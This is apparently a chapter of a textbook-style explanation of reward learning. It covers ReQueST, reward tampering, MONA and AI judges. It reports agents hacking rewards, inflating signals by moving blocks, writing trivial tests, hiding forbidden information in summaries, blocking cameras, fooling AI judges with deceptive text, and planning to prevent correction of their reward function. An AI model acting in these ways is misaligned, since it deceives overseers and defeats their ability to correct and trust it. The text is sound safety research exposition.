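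Many active methods need a further change to meet the rule. Kong and Yang always take the most informative question, and Ji and colleagues never ask when the model is confident, so some questions have no chance of being asked, and no correction can make up for that. Random checks fix this. If the learner asks about confident predictions 1% of the time and weights those answers by 100, the updates are again correct on average, although noisier. The checks can also reveal confident mistakes, such as a prediction, learned from flattered users, that users want flattery.

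The rule is less strict when the rater scores two actions at once. Query-independent corruption cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so choosing or discarding whole pairs cannot reintroduce it. The developer who discards scores above 10 would lose the pair of 14 and 9, but every remaining pair would still favour the reminder by 5. An uneven choice of pairs can still make the agent learn some distinctions more slowly than others. In all these methods except the counterfactual variant that plans in an imagined world, the situations still have to come from real events.

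## Feedback on imagined behaviour: ReQueST

In *ReQueST* ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), people judge clips of imagined behaviour generated by a learned simulator, and the agent enters the real environment only afterwards. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* for tasks in which some states are dangerous, the agent doesn't know which, and asking a person is expensive. ReQueST lets an agent learn from a simulated fall that driving off a cliff is dangerous, which an ordinary learner would discover by doing it in the real environment.

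### From recordings to a plan

The method has five steps:

1. Developers record behaviour in the real environment and train a simulator on the recordings. One part of the simulator generates plausible starting situations, and the other predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Nobody has to score the recordings.
2. A program uses the simulator to build imagined *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions, and looks for ones whose labels would be informative.
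3. A rater watches each trajectory and labels its states as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. A reward model trains on the labels. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the rater is satisfied with the model.
5. The agent acts in the real environment. It repeatedly imagines several courses of action, scores them with the reward model, and starts on the best one. Engineers call this *model predictive control*.

ReQueST's simulator shows raters what an action would lead to, which they would have to imagine when answering a decoupled query.

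The program in step 2 looks for four kinds of trajectory.

| Kind | How the program finds it | What a label can add |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | Several reward models trained on the same labels disagree about it | Settles the disagreement |
| High reward | The reward model predicts as much reward as possible | Exposes behaviour that would exploit the model's errors |
| Low reward | The reward model predicts as little reward as possible | Provides examples of unsafe states, or corrects a harsh prediction |
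| Novel | It is far from every trajectory labelled so far | Covers behaviour the other searches miss |

The first kind applies uncertainty sampling to trajectories that the program builds from scratch, so it isn't limited to what the agent has already done. The high-reward search optimises the learned reward before the agent does, so if the reward model has a flaw that a planner could exploit, the search will tend to find it while a person is still there to correct it.

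An unrestricted search would also exploit the simulator and produce scenes that could never occur. Reddy and colleagues therefore add a penalty for improbable trajectories. Write $J(\tau)$ for how well a trajectory $\tau$ meets one of the four aims and $p(\tau)$ for the probability that the simulator gives it. The program maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows its effect on three imagined clips from a racing game, with invented numbers.

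| Imagined clip | $J$ | $\log p$ | Total, $\lambda = 0$ | Total, $\lambda = 0.01$ | Total, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 0.1 | −1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.90 |
| Two wheels over the edge of the track | 0.6 | −2 | 0.60 | 0.58 | −1.40 |
| A jumble of colours | 0.9 | −40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −39.10 |

Without a penalty, the rater sees a jumble that nobody can judge, but too strong a penalty produces ordinary driving, which teaches the reward model little.

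### Results with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional navigation task and on Car Racing, a video game that the agent sees as images. A program that knew the true rewards supplied the labels. The reward models learned to detect unsafe states that the agent had never visited, and the labels corrected exploitable errors before the agent acted. In its summary of the work, DeepMind (2019) adds that planning helps keep the agent safe afterwards, because the agent can anticipate an unsafe state without learning about it by trial and error.

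ReQueST's reward models also transferred better than those of earlier methods to environments where the agent started in different situations from those in training, but this advantage disappeared when the training and test situations were the same. Synthetic questions therefore seem to help most when the agent will face situations that its recorded behaviour doesn't cover.

These experiments did not resolve the two problems that matter most for people. The simulator learned from random behaviour, which could itself be unsafe in a real environment, and no person had to interpret blurred, imagined images.

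### 160 hours of exploring, 10 hours of rating

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with paid contractors. The agent moved around a 3D arena, seen in first person. Two apples lay in the open, and a third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. An episode lasted up to 900 steps, or about 15 seconds.

| Human work | Material | Time |
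|---|---|---|
| Exploring safely, to train the simulator | 15,000 recordings, about 10 million frames | 160 hours |
| Rating imagined clips of random behaviour | 500 clips | 8 hours |
| Rating imagined clips of high or low predicted reward | 200 clips | 2 hours |

Twenty contractors each explored the arena for eight hours. Their instructions were to visit every part of it, look at everything from many angles and vary their movements, without doing anything unsafe. Eating apples was optional because the simulator had to learn about the whole arena.

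The contractor rated each clip by drawing a *reward sketch*, a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment, while moving a cursor to play the clip forwards and backwards. The curve was to stay at zero when no apple was visible, rise as the agent approached one, and drop straight to the bottom near anything unsafe. Each clip had 50 steps, less than a second of play. The ten hours come to about 51 seconds per sketch, but the paper also gives a figure of about 90 seconds, which would make the total 17.5 hours.

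Each sketch labels many moments. The 700 sketches yielded about 25,000 values, or one for every 1.4 seconds of rating time, compared with the four seconds assumed earlier for a single score. Neighbouring values are nearly the same, so they provide less information than 25,000 separate judgements would. Even so, Rahtz and colleagues found that the agent's performance levelled off after roughly 250 sketches.

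The agent did much worse when contractors gave simpler feedback, marking only the moments when it ate an apple or came close to danger. It barely managed to eat one apple consistently. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had hardly any examples of success.

At $20 an hour, the 170 hours would cost $3,400, of which only $200 is for rating. But ReQueST isn't necessarily the cheapest way to teach a small task. In the time spent exploring, people could give 144,000 scores at four seconds each, and Deep TAMER's trainers taught an agent to bowl with about 1,000 signals. ReQueST compares better when several tasks share an environment, because the simulator contains no information about which behaviour is good and can be reused. If ten tasks in the same arena each needed ten hours of rating, the total would be 260 hours, or 26 hours per task.

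Rahtz and colleagues also describe the contractors' task as extremely monotonous, and some contractors reported mild motion sickness during one round of feedback because the interface lagged. The researchers recommend good pay, free breaks and spreading the work over more people.

### Falling off the edge

In the first of two test environments, the arena had no walls, and falling off ended the episode. The researchers compared ReQueST with a standard reinforcement learner that received the true rewards and a penalty for falling.

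The standard agent learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, and training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena. An agent that moved at random ate one apple and fell in about half its episodes.

All the falls during ReQueST's training happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. The researchers had not tried hard to prevent these, and they expect that more careful explorers could bring the number close to zero. They also removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole process, including collecting new sketches from the contractors. The resulting agent behaved about as safely. The reward model can learn from scenes near the edge that the agent should avoid it, even if the simulator was never trained on a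 fall.

This depends on danger having surroundings that can be observed safely. Rahtz and colleagues give a counterexample in which a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor. The cup is safe, but if the robot loosens its grip slightly, the cup breaks almost immediately. They suggest recording similar accidents with plastic cups, hoping that the simulator would generalise to porcelain ones.

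### Dangerous blocks

The second environment combined human raters with an opportunity to tamper. As in REALab, the distance between two blocks encoded the reward that a standard agent received, and the agent could push the blocks. The researchers counted any contact with the blocks as unsafe. They placed them at random around the button by the gate, so the blocks could lie between the agent and the apples.

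The standard agent barely performed the task. It moved the blocks as far apart as possible, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode, when the blocks returned to their places. The inflated signal also hid the rewards for apples, so the agent could no longer learn from them.

ReQueST produced the only agent that could do the task. The agent still touched the blocks, and unsafe behaviour was more common than in the cliff environment. The researchers attribute this to the smaller arenas, where the blocks were hard to avoid. As before, leaving out recordings with unsafe contact did not significantly change the agent's safety, and the simpler labels gave poor results.

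The experiment provides limited evidence about tampering because contractors had explicit instructions to draw the lowest possible value whenever the agent came too close to a red block, even if it was also near an apple. The agent therefore avoided a hazard that the designers had identified in advance. Rahtz and colleagues did not test a tampering-agnostic rater, who would not have marked contact as bad. They acknowledge that future systems may find ways to tamper that people cannot recognise.

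Second, the standard agent read its reward from the blocks, while the ReQueST agent got its reward from a model trained on sketches. The ReQueST agent's reward never passed through the blocks, so moving them could not have increased it even if the contractors had ignored the blocks. The experiment cannot separate this protection from the effect of the contractors' warnings.

### Labels gathered before the agent acts

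ReQueST protects against tampering mainly by having raters finish before the agent takes its first action, so the agent cannot change their labels. Kumar and colleagues likewise expect few or no opportunities to tamper when all the learning uses data collected before the agent acts. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* describes an agent that instead learns its reward function while maximising it. Human feedback then becomes something to optimise, and the agent may gain by manipulating the person who gives it.

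The agent must also have no reason to replace its reward function later. Everitt and colleagues analyse this problem in their work on reward tampering. Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function in force at step $t$, and $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ the reward it gives to state $S_t$. At step $k$, an ordinary agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

which it can increase by changing $\Theta_t$. The remedy, which they trace to a 2007 proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to judge the whole future by the present reward function:

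$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. It gains a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses one for each rock, but it can step on a tile that makes rocks earn points too. With one diamond and two rocks, an ordinary agent can step on the tile, move everything to the goal and receive 3 points. An agent that judges plans by the original reward function values this plan at $1 - 2 = -1$, so it fetches only the diamond.

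An agent that expects people to change its reward function, and plans for this, has a reason to prevent the change, because its later actions would serve a different goal. In a version of the example where two people chase the agent to give it feedback, one an expert and the other a fool who approves of everything, such an agent runs from both. An agent that plans as if its reward function will stay the same runs from neither. ReQueST's planner works this way because it scores every imagined step with one fixed reward model, so it has no reason to prevent developers from retraining that model. This result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect the reward function, for example, the agent might gain by changing it to appear more cooperative.

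Planning with a simulator doesn't prevent tampering by itself. Many planning agents learn to predict the reward signal they receive. Once such an agent has bumped into a block and received a large reward, a good model will predict a large reward for doing it again, so the agent will plan to do it. The table compares two plans in the dangerous-blocks arena, again with invented numbers.

| What the reward model learned from | Walking to an apple | Pushing the blocks apart |
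|---|---|---|
| Rewards read from the blocks | 1 | 50 |
| Labels from raters who mark contact as bad | 0.8 | −1 |
| Labels from raters who ignore the blocks | 0.8 | 0 |

If raters ignore the blocks when labelling, the agent has no reason to push them or to avoid them, so it would probably still knock into them on its way to an apple. The collisions would not affect its own reward model, but they could do damage if anything else relied on the blocks.

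### Errors that a fixed reward model keeps

A fixed reward model keeps its mistakes while the agent acts. Rahtz and colleagues' sketches rewarded closeness to an apple, so an agent guided by them alone would have walked up to an apple and stood there. To make it eat the apple, they wrote a rule that added 100 points when the predicted reward rose high and then dropped suddenly, as it would when an apple disappeared. Sometimes the agent gamed this rule without tampering with it. Instead of eating the apple, it walked up to it, turned sharply away, looked back and repeated this to collect the bonus again.

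When a reward model evaluates images, the agent can also tamper with its reward by changing those images. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that covers its camera with pictures of diamonds. This leaves the reward function and its labels unchanged, so evaluating future outcomes with the current reward function doesn't remove the incentive. They propose basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on raw images. An agent that has covered its own camera still has the information that the diamonds are pictures, but the proposal works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

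The simulator makes errors too. In Rahtz and colleagues' experiments, apples flickered in and out of view, and long imagined sequences sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colours. If the blocks were not visible in the first frame, the simulator put them in arbitrary places, so the researchers started the agent where it could see them. Blurred images also made the contractors' sketches less accurate, so errors in the simulator led to errors in the reward model. More recordings helped, but the improvement appeared to level off at around 100,000, and the researchers suspected the network's design was the main limit.

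Ideally, developers would run the finished agent in the simulator and approve it before it acted for real. Rahtz and colleagues' simulator was not accurate enough for this, and they chose the settings of their reward models by trying agents in the real arena. Where mistakes are dangerous, that would risk the accidents the method is meant to prevent. Planning was also slow. Each time it planned, the agent imagined 128 random courses of action, each 100 steps long, and followed the best for 50 steps. A 15-second episode took about 15 minutes, even with 50 machines in parallel.

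Learned simulators have since improved. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained an agent called Dreamer 4 inside a simulator learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft. The agent obtained diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without practising in the game itself. The simulator could learn mostly from plain video and needed only a small amount of footage with the players' actions recorded. Where suitable video already exists, this could reduce the 160 hours of exploring that made up ReQueST's largest use of human time. However, the agent did not learn from people's judgements of imagined behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show whether better simulators also reduce the number of labels needed.

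### When the world changes

Labels gathered in advance go out of date. When a new obstacle appears in the arena, or the assistant's user changes jobs, developers have to collect new recordings and labels. Kumar and colleagues expect real systems to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which lets the agent's actions influence later feedback.

Gathering labels in advance removes the agent's incentive to influence the rater, but the agent can still influence the rater by accident. Suppose an assistant has spent a year suggesting games, and its user has become dependent on them. The user may now approve of imagined evenings of play that they would have rejected a year earlier. An assistant with a fixed reward model would not have suggested the games to obtain these labels, because its planning ignored later labels, but the next reward model will still learn from them.

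Everitt and colleagues offer a possible remedy that resembles the counterfactual oracle. The agent would use real feedback to predict what the user would have said if a simple, safe policy had been acting all along, and would then pursue the goals implied by that prediction. In the example, it would estimate what the user would want without the year of games. The agent would need a causal model of both the user and the environment, and the calculations can take a lot of computing power.

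Imagined behaviour is also less useful when the behaviour consists of words. An imagined push does not move the real block, but an imagined flattering message can still influence the user who reads it to give feedback. Decoupled approval has the same difficulty with written answers.

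## Approving larger steps with AI raters: MONA

MONA ("myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval") trains an agent on each step using only that step's score, which includes a rater's forecast of how useful the step will be. A step can be as large as a whole answer or plan, so an episode may need only a few judgements, and a language model can supply them. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA at Google DeepMind for agents whose strategies people may no longer be able to follow. MONA omits the independent query used in decoupled approval, so it loses that method's protection against tampering that pays off immediately.

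### The two objectives

In state $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises

$$r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big],$$

which is the reward now plus the discounted rewards of all later steps. MONA looks for the action that maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the rater's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The immediate reward is often zero halfway through a long task, so most of the training signal there comes from the rater's estimate.

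Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of *reward hacking*, their term for getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want. A single-step hack is one bad action that scores well, while a multi-step hack needs at least two steps that achieve nothing separately, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting its absence. They proved that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state and scores of its current step, whereas an ordinary agent also has an incentive to control those of every later step. A MONA agent therefore gains nothing by setting up tampering in advance. But the current scores include the rater's approval, so the agent can still gain by misleading the rater about its current action.

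The rater has to predict an action's results without seeing them, as in a decoupled query. If approval depends on the actual results, later rewards affect the current score, which is why hacking returned in the experiment with the frozen model.

An agent trained this way can outperform its rater. Suppose approval equals the reward an expert could expect to collect by taking over after the action. The agent then takes the best first step at every state, and a standard theorem guarantees that it does at least as well as the expert. Sun and colleagues trained an agent with the same kind of feedback, and it beat its expert on Acrobot.

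### Writing tests, then code

In the first of two language-model tasks, the agent receives a programming problem in plain English and writes ten tests for a solution. It then writes code, which the researchers score by the share of those tests it passes. Another language model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions do not mention whether the tests cover the whole problem. The agent can therefore write correct but trivial tests, such as one that checks only an empty list, and pass them with code that always returns zero.

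The score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the code. With invented scores, the two methods value the first step as follows.

| Tests | Score for tests | Later score for code | Value to ordinary learning | Value to MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods identical feedback and trained each ten times. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning reached a high measured reward, but its code did badly on thorough tests that it never saw. The MONA agent reached a lower measured reward but wrote better code. Both agents tried trivial tests during training, but only the ordinary agent learned to keep writing them.

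The result depends on the rater liking thorough tests at least slightly more than trivial ones. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025), Filan pressed Lindner, one of the researchers, on this point. A rater that looked only at correctness would score trivial tests just as highly, and they are easier to write. Lindner replied that the language model probably also favoured thoroughness without being told to, as a person would, and that the team had not tried a rater that scored only correctness. MONA would not correct a rater that preferred trivial tests.

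The underlying model already solved such problems well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this affects what the agent explores. In the other language-model task, about loan applications, an ordinary agent learned to hide forbidden information in its summaries for use in a later decision, but a MONA agent did not.

### Blocking the camera

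Camera Dropbox is a small grid world with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent should push one box into the hole, and the camera then ends the episode. The agent earns 1 point for each box it puts in the hole and loses 0.01 points for any other move. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can put both boxes in the hole.

The researchers trained a separate policy to push in only one box, and used the reward it could expect from each position as approval. Suppose the intended solution takes seven moves, which earns $1 - 0.06 = 0.94$, and the hack takes 20, which earns $2 - 0.18 = 1.82$. Ordinary learning favours the hack. A MONA agent compares only the next moves. After a move towards the hole, the one-box policy would need six more moves and could expect 0.95. After a move towards the camera, it might need eight and could expect 0.93. Blocking the camera would not raise the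 expected reward, because the one-box policy would not exploit it.

In this example, approval favours the right move by only 0.02, so a small error can reverse the ranking. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the approval and letting the agent plan several moves ahead. With a very short horizon, the agent often failed at the task. With a somewhat longer one, it could use the real rewards to make up for the rater's mistakes, but when the horizon was long enough to include the hack, the agent hacked again. Lindner told Filan that horizons of roughly five to 15 moves still worked with noisy approval, and that the noise had done less damage than expected.

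Developers could find that range in the grid world because they knew the hack. Longer horizons were safe in a variant where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, but in a real task nobody knows how many steps an undiscovered hack would take. Planning further ahead also doesn't always help. Lindner gave an example with two paths, one with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other with rewards of −1, 10 and −100. An agent picks the first path if it looks one or three steps ahead, but the second if it looks two steps ahead.

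Random noise also does less harm to training than systematic mistakes, which human raters make. Lindner considered it an open question whether some of these mistakes would lead raters to reward the preparations for a hack.

### Replacing the ideal rater

Approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already behaved as intended, and a developer who had such a policy could just use it. Heath therefore built versions with noisy, deliberately wrong and learned approval. In the learned version, one small model predicts how likely intended behaviour is after a move, another predicts how likely hacking is, and the approval is the first prediction minus the second.

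| | Ordinary learning | MONA, ideal approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Episodes with intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The first two columns come from data the original team released, so they confirm what that team measured without repeating its training. Only the last column is new, and Heath's agent trained for just 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. Episodes last up to 50 steps, so the agent may have completed as few as 31. Heath also ran most settings only once. Heath saw no strong return of hacking with learned approval, but gives no separate figures for the noisy and wrong versions.

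Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. The zero in the last column is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Longer training might have raised the 11.9%, so that figure is equally weak evidence that learned approval is useless.

### Fewer judgements, but longer ones

No person supplied scores in any of the MONA experiments, so the effect of larger steps on raters' time can only be estimated. If an agent worked at a computer for eight hours and clicked once every five seconds, a rater who scored every click would give 5,760 scores, which would take 6.4 hours at four seconds each. Lindner suggested letting an agent work for about an hour and then judging whether its approach is good, which would require eight judgements. If each took ten minutes, the rater would spend 80 minutes in total. The number of judgements would fall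 720-fold, but the time spent would fall by about four-fifths.

Each judgement also gives the agent less detailed feedback. One score for an hour's work doesn't show which of 720 clicks helped, so the credit assignment problem returns within the step. The agent may need more episodes to learn the same skill, which could offset part of the saving. However, Lindner said that MONA sometimes explored more efficiently in the experiments because the agent found good first steps early and then practised from there. Lindner still expected approval to be expensive, probably costing more than the cheaper computation saves.

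Raters can also imagine the results of larger steps more easily. Chatbot training already uses such steps. Developers usually score one complete answer at a time and do not pass credit between turns, so Lindner described present-day RLHF as close to MONA.

Approval can also be much more elaborate than a single score. Farquhar and colleagues mention prediction markets, tournaments and whole research projects as ways to judge one step during training. If a method needs few judgements, developers can spend heavily on each one, though their total spending may then not fall.

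### What AI labels cost

A language model can score a step for a small fraction of a person's wage. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared AI and human labels for hate speech in TikTok comments. Labelling 530 comments cost $0.57 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and $44 with people recruited online. If those prices held for the 100 million scores in the 3D world, the scores would cost about $110,000 from the AI and $8.3 million from people.

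Human labels can cost more than their list price. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which asked whether "they" referred to one person or several, crowdworkers charged $0.41 a label. The researchers discarded unreliable participants' work but still had to pay for it, so each usable label cost $0.93. The paper also warns that AI companies sell their services at a loss, which would mean that the prices developers pay understate the true cost of AI labels.

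Longer answers and more careful judges raise the price. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used judges that reason before giving a score. The judges ran on 32 processors for up to 120 hours, the same number of processors as the model being trained. They gave at least 1.2 million scores, so each score cost at most about 0.6 cents if a processor rents for $2 an hour. That is several times the price of labelling a comment, but still less than the cost of four seconds of a rater's time at $20 an hour.

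It is unclear how much developers already save this way. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the balance between human and AI preferences used to train the latest models is not public.

### How often AI raters agree with people

On many labelling tasks, a language model agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and an AI judge decided whether chatbot answers broke particular rules. The judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two students and an AI judge scored answers from 1 to 5. The judge gave the same score as one student 80% of the time and as the other 62%. The students gave the same score as each other 56% of the time.

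AI raters can agree with humans about as well as humans agree with each other because the task is hard for everyone. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the hardest category, what became of a claim after a user disputed it, kappa was 0.52 between AI and human labels and 0.54 between two human experts.

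These averages hide some failures. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's instructions until it matched human labels on 80% of a small sample, but it matched only 51.9% on the full set. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested two judges on new examples after similar adjustments. One judge's kappa stayed at 0.71, while the other's fell from 0.56 to 0.35. Developers need fresh human labels to find out whether a judge's agreement with humans holds on new examples.

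The judge's errors also tend to fall on important examples. *RLTHF* (2025) argues that the examples an AI judge finds difficult are often those that matter most for adapting a model to a specialised task, and proposes sending them to people. Random human checks would also catch mistakes the judge makes confidently, and they would be affordable. At the prices for TikTok comments, a million AI labels cost about $1,100, and having people check 1% of them would add about $830.

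### Answers that exploit their judge

All of these agreement figures were measured on answers from models that hadn't been trained to score well with the judge. A model trained on a judge's ratings learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, as it would with a reward model.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on school mathematics problems. Other language models judged whether each answer was correct, without seeing reference answers. The table shows the smaller model's results over 150 training steps under three judges from the same family.

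| Judge's size (parameters) | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Some of the mistakes that judges accepted did not look suspicious. In one case, every step was right until the final sum. Larger judges in the same family were harder to fool, but no judge produced a clear gain in accuracy. For the smaller model, this was partly because training was short, since rewarding actually correct answers gave no detectable gain either. The larger model did improve by about five percentage points when Wang rewarded correct answers.

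Liu and colleagues obtained a more worrying result with stronger judges. They treated one capable model as the standard of quality and used its scores to train smaller judges, which were then used to train other models. When the judges did not reason, the trained models' scores from them rose while their scores from the standard model fell, so a developer could at least detect the problem. When the judges did reason, scores from the standard model rose too. But the trained model had learned a pattern of deceptive text that earned high scores from both the judge and the standard model, even though the standard model's instructions included a safeguard against such text. The same pattern worked on a public benchmark with a different judge, where an 8-billion-parameter model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against a much stronger model. A second AI judge is therefore an unreliable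 check on the first.

Kenton and colleagues, whose mathematics experiment also produced answers that fooled an AI judge, asked their judge for eight independent votes on each answer and averaged them. This reduces random error but takes eight times as much computation, and all eight votes share the same weaknesses. The model exploited a still weaker judge sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this. They also note that without correct answers to compare against, a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

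In these mathematics and writing experiments, the model mostly received one score for each complete answer. A myopic learner would have faced the same incentive, so MONA would not have prevented the exploitation.

### Why an independent query would not help

AI raters remove one source of corruption. A developer can send every query to a fresh copy of a frozen model, so the agent's earlier actions cannot affect later ratings by changing the rater's mood or habits, as they could with a human. If the agent also cannot alter the rater's program, its instructions or the stored scores, little remains of the corruption that decoupled approval was designed to cancel.

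The remaining danger is that the text being judged can influence the judge. An answer that flatters its judge or gives it instructions is a self-aggrandizing action, and an independent query does not help, because an AI judge, like a human one, must read the text to score it. Myopic training removes the incentive to write text that only makes the judge more generous later, but text that impresses a judge later will often impress it immediately too.

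### How large a step can be

Which hacks MONA can prevent depends on the size of a step. In Camera Dropbox, each step is one move, so the agent cannot both block the camera and exploit the blockage in a single step. If a step were a complete 50-move plan, it could contain the whole hack, and only a rater who noticed the blocked camera could stop the agent from learning it.

Farquhar and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem in the coding task. Even with good tests, an agent could write a program that recognised each test's input and returned the expected output. A MONA agent could do this too, because the whole trick takes place in the second step. The researchers had spotted the trick, so they were able to discourage it with a penalty of 0.002 points per character, since a program that lists every answer is long.

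They advise using the largest step that a rater can evaluate accurately, while keeping it well below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable harm. Lindner added that a step should be too small for the agent to set up something its developers cannot undo. Both limits get tighter as agents become more capable, since a stronger agent can do more in an hour. Larger steps may therefore save fewer judgements for the agents that most need supervision. Tools that help people evaluate long pieces of work would counteract this by letting them judge larger steps.

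### Objections and the price in performance

Forecasting can lead a rater to reward a hack. Filan, drawing on an earlier argument by the researcher Richard Ngo, described an agent that sets up a company. The rater approves because it correctly predicts large profits but does not see that they will come from misconduct. It would have no reason to approve if it foresaw neither, and would refuse if it foresaw both. Lindner agreed that MONA fails when the rater foresees only the profits. He thought this could happen with a prediction market, because some traders might foresee the profits without caring about their source, but considered it less likely with a person who thinks through how a plan would work.

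An agent trained on apparent usefulness may also learn steps that look sensible but accomplish nothing. A rater's small mistakes, though, need not stop the agent from finishing its task. If a rater approves opening the timetable for the wrong day, the next state shows the wrong timetable, and the rater can approve going back. The agent wastes a step but still books the train. This works only if mistakes become visible, and a rater may never notice the errors in a persuasive but false report.

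MONA has the rater judge actions instead of choosing them because judging an action can be easier than coming up with it. Lindner gave the example of research proposals, where a supervisor often recognises an excellent idea that they would not have had. MONA is of little use for tasks where judging is only slightly easier.

The method rules out some good strategies along with the bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the program AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's move looked like a blunder but proved to be brilliant, and they doubt that an agent dependent on human approval would have learned it. Filan, who follows computer Go, argued that a panel of experts with time to think might have approved the move, since commentators found it strange but took it seriously. Filan also proposed training a Go program on the approval of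 a strong amateur-level program and measuring how far it surpasses its rater, a test that would need no human raters.

For the systems of 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended improving monitoring before adopting MONA, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They expected MONA to become worthwhile once agents can hide their failures from monitors, or earlier where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable. They argue that training an ordinary agent against a weak monitor can make matters worse, because the agent learns whichever bad behaviour the monitor misses. A MONA agent gains from disguising a step only if the disguise makes that step look more useful to its rater.
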